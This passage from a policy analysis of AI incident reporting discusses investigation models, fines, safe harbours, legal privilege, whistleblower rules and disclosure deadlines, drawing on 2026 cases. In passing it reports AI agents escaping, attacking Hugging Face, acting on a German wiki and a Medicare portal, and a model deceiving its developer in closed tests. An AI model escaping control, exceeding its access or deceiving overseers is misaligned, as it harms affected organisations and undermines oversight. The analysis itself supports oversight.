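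- **Staff.** The AI Office has about 125 employees, The New Indian Express reported in October. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gives a slightly higher total, with only 40 working on AI safety. Those 40 also have to supervise every other developer of advanced models.
- **Access to models.** The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of US export control orders. A European power to evaluate an American model may be worth little if Washington won't let the model out.

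US authorities can compel answers more easily from American companies. The Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. But the commission is looking for violations of consumer protection law, so it could establish that a company misled its customers without finding out why an agent escaped.

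### Estimating how many incidents are missing

A regulator that learns of incidents from both companies and the press can use the overlap between the two sets of reports to estimate how many incidents it has missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

Suppose a company has reported 30 incidents, and the press and victims have independently uncovered 12, of which six are also on the company's list. The company has therefore reported half of the incidents that outsiders found. If it reports the same share of all its incidents, its 30 are half of the total, so there were about 60. In general,

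total ≈ (company's count × outsiders' count) / number on both lists

These figures are invented, and the estimate assumes that neither list influences the other. In practice, large incidents tend to appear on both lists, and companies search their records after reading about a case in the news. Both effects increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. The method also can't count incidents that outsiders had no chance of noticing, such as a model that deceives only its developer. The result is therefore best treated as a minimum, but an estimate of 60 would still give a regulator good reason to question a list of 30.

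### Three models for future investigations

An investigation can depend on the developer's invitation, on a legal duty to hire an accredited investigator, or on a public body with its own powers.

| | Voluntary invitation | Accredited investigator | Standing public investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The developer | The developer, because the law requires it after a serious incident | The investigator |
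| Access | Whatever the developer allows | A legal minimum: transcripts, staff and the models involved | The same, plus the power to compel documents and testimony |
| Staff | A few specialists for days or weeks | Several approved organisations with secure facilities | A permanent team with its own computing |
| Main threat to independence | The need for another invitation | The developer's fee | Political pressure |

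**Voluntary invitations** are the quickest to arrange, and would work better if companies signed standard terms before anything went wrong. The investigators should set the dates, and the developer should redact only on listed grounds, such as an unfixed security flaw. METR wants companies to keep a systematic log of incidents and have outsiders lead the investigations of the worst ones, or at least review them in depth. It expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months, but a narrower first inquiry could give the public the basic facts sooner.

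The terms should also cover the model itself. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack and closed it to researchers. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented METR from testing whether the model would do the same thing again. Investigators need a sealed environment where they can run such a model safely.

**Accredited investigators** would resemble financial auditors, whom public companies must hire. A well-known weakness of auditing is that the client pays the auditor and may replace one who causes trouble. A regulator could avoid this by assigning the investigator and paying them from a levy on all large developers.

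Finding enough qualified people without conflicts of interest would be harder. According to The Decoder, METR, for example, has run pilot projects with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and gives the AI Office technical support. Barring anyone with such ties would exclude some of the people best able to do the work, so it would be more practical to require investigators to disclose their ties and bar them from taking other work from the same developer for a year or two.

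**A standing public investigator** is the only one of the three that could insist on pursuing the questions OpenAI left out. It could ask who saw the message board in May and interview them, even if the company disliked the answers. Senator Markey's proposed federal board would be a step towards one in the US.

Such a body would need at least 13 investigators to carry out ten full investigations a year, if each took five people three months. Adding lawyers, engineers and security staff might double that number. Recruiting them may be difficult. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that governing agents takes deep technical expertise and expensive institutions, which governments currently struggle to provide. They also consider intermittent oversight inadequate for agents, so a permanent team would be better than one assembled after each incident.

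An investigator with legal powers would still need the developer's help. METR relied on OpenAI's researchers to explain how they had compiled the data, and a subpoena might have made those researchers more guarded. An AI investigator would need an arrangement like the NTSB's in US air accident investigations. The NTSB lets the manufacturer's engineers take part because they know the aircraft, but it controls the investigation and writes the findings.

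GovAI's recommendations on reporting would help under any of these models. If governments specify which evidence developers must preserve, an investigator who arrives months later can still examine it. If developers must also report near misses, the investigator can check those reports against the developers' internal logs for omissions.

The models can also be combined. A small invited team could start within days and publish the basic facts, and a public investigator could later examine whatever the developer had excluded. Developers would then have less reason to impose narrow terms on the first team, since the investigator could question witnesses under oath about the same matters.

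## Reasons to report and reasons to stay silent

Investigators can only examine incidents they hear about, and often only the developer can tell them. Reporting can hurt the developer. Affected organisations may sue, regulators may open inquiries, and customers may move to a rival that has not disclosed its own incidents. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, for example, it faced demands from state attorneys general and the European Commission. A report may also reveal something useful about an unreleased model.

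A company that stays silent avoids these consequences only if nobody finds out. If someone does, the company faces most of them anyway, and may also have to pay a fine and explain why it hid the incident. In the meantime, the same failure may happen again, or an attacker may exploit a flaw that the affected organisation would have fixed if it had known.

### A comparison of costs

Suppose a developer considers only its own money. Let R be the cost of reporting an incident and q the chance that a hidden incident comes out. D is what exposure would cost the company, F is the fine for not reporting, and H is the company's own loss from further harm that a report would have prevented. Silence is cheaper when

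q × (D + F) + H < R

so the developer reports only if q is above (R − H) / (D + F).

Suppose, with invented figures, that R is $50 million, D is $80 million, F is $1 million and H is $2 million. D is larger than R because concealment angers customers and regulators. The threshold is then 48/81, or about 59%.

| Change to the example | Report if the chance of discovery is above |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
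| No fine | 60% |
| Fine of $3 million | 58% |
| Fine of $100 million | 27% |
| Fine of $600 million | 7% |
| Reporting costs $25 million instead of $50 million | 28% |
| Further harm costs the company $20 million instead of $2 million | 37% |

A $1 million fine, the most California can impose for one violation, changes the threshold by less than one percentage point. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much every 26 minutes. The $600 million fine is 3% of that company's revenue, in line with the maximum under the EU AI Act. Halving the cost of reporting has about the same effect as a $100 million fine.

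Real companies don't base the decision to report on money alone. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed incidents that nobody else had noticed, perhaps because their executives felt obliged to or because their staff would have objected to secrecy.

How much reporting harms a developer also depends on whether its competitors report. A developer that is alone in reporting its incidents looks like the most dangerous company in the industry. The same disclosure does much less damage when every developer has to report, so a company that wants to be open has a good reason to support compulsory reporting.

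### What raises the chance of discovery

Outsiders can discover an incident if it leaves traces on their systems, and better logs and signed agent requests would help them do so. When a model deceives its developer in a closed test, it leaves no such traces, so discovery depends on the developer's staff.

Suppose each employee who knows about a hidden incident has a 2% chance of revealing it within a year, independently of the others. If ten people know, the chance that it comes out is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. If 50 know, it is about 64%. The independence assumption is too strong, because one dismissal can frighten everybody at once. Still, protecting employees may do more to encourage companies to report than a small fine would. A company that wants to hide an incident also has a reason to tell few of its engineers, which prevents the rest from learning from it.

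Voluntary guidance may worsen the legal consequences for a developer caught concealing anomalous AI behaviour. National Law Review expects the federal practices of October 2026 to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. If so, a company that ignored them and did not report the behaviour would be in a weaker position in court.

### Higher fines

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute, sets the fine according to the severity of the violation and lets only the state attorney general sue for it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both laws require all frontier developers to report, but these fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

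The fines also apply only if the incident was reportable, and few of the 2026 incidents clearly were. For most of them, the expected fine for not reporting was close to zero, so raising the maximum fine without widening the definitions of a reportable incident would achieve little.

Legislators have considered much larger fines. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the fines could have reached $100 million and $300 million. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, and its author, Scott Wiener, calls the veto a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). New York's legislature passed fines of $10 million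 and $30 million, but the governor negotiated them down, and the New York Law Journal (2025) describes the final stakes as "modest".

Very large fines give lawyers more reason to interpret the duty to report narrowly, and they may discourage a company from looking for incidents it would then have to report. A separate duty to look for incidents would reduce the second problem.

IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests that developers in voluntary schemes pay a deposit, which they would get back in stages if they took part in good faith. Withholding a refund could be easier than winning a lawsuit, but somebody would have to judge good faith, and a developer that hid an incident well would still get its money back.

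### Confidential reports

California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so a journalist or a rival can't obtain them by filing a request. This reduces the risk that reporting an incident will bring bad publicity or help competitors.

It does much less to reduce legal risk. California officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, although they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. New York's office must consider sending reports to the state attorney general, who can sue the company. The reporting provisions of both laws don't bar the use of reports in court.

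Legislators could bar the use of these reports as evidence. CIRCIA, the US law on cyber incidents, generally keeps the reports it requires out of evidence but leaves the company's ordinary records available, so a plaintiff can still prove a case from logs and emails. This is a sensible compromise, but a victim who doesn't know an agent was in its systems won't ask for any logs. A bar on using reports should therefore come with a duty to tell affected parties.

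### Safe harbours for early reports

A safe harbour is a promise that a company will avoid certain penalties if it meets set conditions. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports, and IAPS proposes protection from liability arising from reporting.

The value of a safe harbour depends on the penalty it removes. If a company has a 20% chance of paying a $1 million fine, waiving the fine is worth $200,000 to it, far less than the $50 million cost of reporting in the example. Waiving California's current fines would therefore change little. A safe harbour would be worth much more if fines were larger, so the two remedies work better together.

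A company might also use self-reporting to escape the consequences of harming someone. To prevent this, a safe harbour could waive regulators' fines but leave victims free to claim compensation. The company should keep this protection only if it reports what it knows within days of discovery, preserves the evidence and fixes the fault.

A pilot makes sense because nobody knows how much more companies would reveal. A better measure of its success than the number of reports is the share of incidents discovered by outsiders that the company had already reported, since a company could file trivial reports to protect itself.

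### When lawyers control the investigation

Legal privilege lets a company withhold from its opponents confidential communications with its lawyers and some material prepared for a lawsuit. The federal guidance doesn't address privilege. A note by lawyers in National Law Review advises companies to have counsel direct investigations and after-action reports where appropriate.

Typically, the company hires a law firm, which hires technical investigators who report to the lawyers. The original logs don't become privileged, but the investigators' analysis of why an agent escaped and why staff misread the alert may. Sharing that analysis with a victim or another developer can waive the privilege, so lawyers often advise against it. Even the company's own engineers may hear only a spoken summary.

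For a 2023 article, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. They found that after cyberattacks, lawyers often discouraged written reports and limited who saw the findings, which made it harder for companies to learn from their own breaches.

AI developers could run two inquiries. Engineers would write a factual account to share, with a timeline, the technical cause and the repairs, and lawyers would advise separately on liability. Legislators could also let companies give a document to a regulator without losing legal privilege over it. Engineers may write less frankly if they expect opponents in a lawsuit to read their account. That is a drawback, but other developers can't learn from a frank analysis that stays in a law firm's files.

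### Evidence from aviation and medicine

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

The US set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* sets out its terms. NASA, the independent recipient, returns the identifying part of each report to the reporter and keeps no copy. The aviation regulator waives fines for inadvertent violations reported within ten days. Crimes, accidents, deliberate violations and repeat offenders get no such protection.

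The system has received more than two million reports. This shows that people will report their mistakes if the terms are right, but the total does not measure what share of mistakes they report. By comparison, SAFE, a reporting scheme for AI, has no formal safe harbour and sends reports to the alliance that runs it rather than to an independent body, according to TinyFish.

A legal duty to report can achieve very little by itself. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general estimated that state rules required hospitals to report about 12% of the events that harmed Medicare patients nationwide. Hospitals reported only about 1% of all the harmful events, which is at most one in twelve of those they had to report. Most of the unreported events weren't in the hospitals' internal reporting systems either, which suggests that staff had failed to recognise them rather than hidden them.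 AI developers had similar trouble in 2026.

Drug side effects are also severely under-reported, in schemes that rely largely on doctors coming forward. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) draws on other industries to recommend combining mandatory and voluntary reports with reports from the public.

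Some of aviation's conditions would suit AI well, especially the independent recipient, the short deadline and the clear exclusions. The deadline would have to start when the problem is discovered, because a pilot usually notices a mistake much sooner than a developer does.

Anonymity is harder to transfer from aviation to AI. The US has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers. Readers could probably guess which company had 1,200 agents sharing a message board, even if the report didn't name it. Anonymity would work better for individual employees, unless only a few people knew about the incident.

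Immunity also matters less to people whose mistakes are unlikely to be discovered. A pilot who strays from the assigned altitude knows that air traffic controllers may have seen it, but outsiders are much less likely to find out that a model misbehaved in a developer's closed test. A safe harbour would therefore attract reports mainly about incidents that reached outsiders, and authorities would still need compulsory reporting to learn about internal near misses.

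### Protection for employees

California protects any employee who tells the authorities about a breach of the law, such as a developer's failure to report a critical safety incident. It also protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" who report a danger that breaks no law, but only if the danger stems from a catastrophic risk. The law sets the same thresholds for catastrophic risk as for catastrophic harm.

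The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it is unclear how many employees have the law's extra protection. Contractors and outside evaluators do not have it. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules, but the state's general whistleblower law covers contractors and dangers to even one person. The EU's whistleblower directive also protects family members. Similar protection could matter in the San Francisco area, where both spouses often work in AI.

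The California law does not cover many of the 2026 incidents. For example, an employee who had told the attorney general about OpenAI's agents on the German wiki would have struggled to show either a breach of the law or a catastrophic risk.

The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000. A lawsuit by the employee is a stronger deterrent. Once the employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it and brief directors every quarter.

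The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues with power to fix the problem. It doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR, and a dispute at OpenAI centred on contact with outside evaluators.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to an Associated Press story published by Scripps News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

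According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI suspected the three safety researchers it dismissed of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with the outside researcher on Signal, a messaging app. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. In a statement quoted by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in their public letter.

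All three fired researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post quoted by Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

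Balesni says he had permission to discuss a proposal with the outside researcher and had removed company secrets from it. The outside researcher denies leaking confidential information to the press. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she opened one sensitive message by mistake, reported it immediately, and had asked almost a year earlier for that access to be removed. OpenAI said the access itself was not the problem.

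No independent body has established which account is right. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they may have frightened other staff. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders. If dismissals like these halved each person's chance of speaking up in the earlier example, from 2% to 1%, the chance of at least one of ten people revealing an incident would fall from 18% to about 10%.

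Clear written rules would help both sides. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" and tells its employees to share information with them, except in categories such as model architectures. Legislators could go further by adding approved evaluators to the list of protected recipients, with similar exceptions for the most valuable secrets.

### Confidential first, public later

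The public has a strong claim to know about these incidents because it bears much of the risk and because officials make mistakes. California decided that the Hugging Face attack wasn't reportable, and people could challenge that decision only because the companies had already made the attack public.

The anonymised annual summaries planned in California and New York won't meet this need. New York's first is due in 2028, so an incident reported there in January 2027 might appear a year later as part of a total.

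CircleID's *SAFE for Whom?*, written from a pilot's perspective, proposes keeping reports confidential and making the lessons public, with narrow, time-limited exceptions. The company could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but would not decide alone whether publication was safe.

One version would require a confidential report within 72 hours of discovery and a public summary within 60 days. Applied to three cases from 2026, it gives these dates:

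| Case | Developer knew by | Confidential report due | Public summary due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | Probably 21 June | 24 June | 20 August | Outside researchers published on 4 September |
| Medicare portal | 12 August | 15 August | 11 October | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September; public by 24 September |
| Philadelphia tip | 28 September | 1 October | 27 November | Police heard on 7 October; public on 9 October |

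Under the rule, the public would have learned about the wiki two weeks sooner. In the other two cases the public heard well before the 60 days ended, so the limit should be treated as a deadline rather than a reason to wait. The larger benefit in the Medicare case is the confidential report, which would have come almost four weeks before OpenAI's email, provided that the report also went to the agency.

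Publication might have to wait if an affected organisation hasn't fixed its flaw. The regulator could then extend the period by 30 days at a time and publish the number of extensions. The summary should also include at least the dates, what the agent did, how many organisations it affected, which safeguard failed and what the developer changed. Otherwise companies could publish summaries too vague for others to learn from.

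Temporary confidentiality encourages reporting less than permanent confidentiality does. In the earlier example, the threshold would be 47% if temporary confidentiality cut the cost of reporting to $40 million, and 28% if permanent confidentiality cut it to $25 million. The weaker incentive seems worth accepting, because other developers can't avoid a failure they haven't heard of, and GovAI notes that the EU's rules don't require companies to routinely share lessons from such failures.
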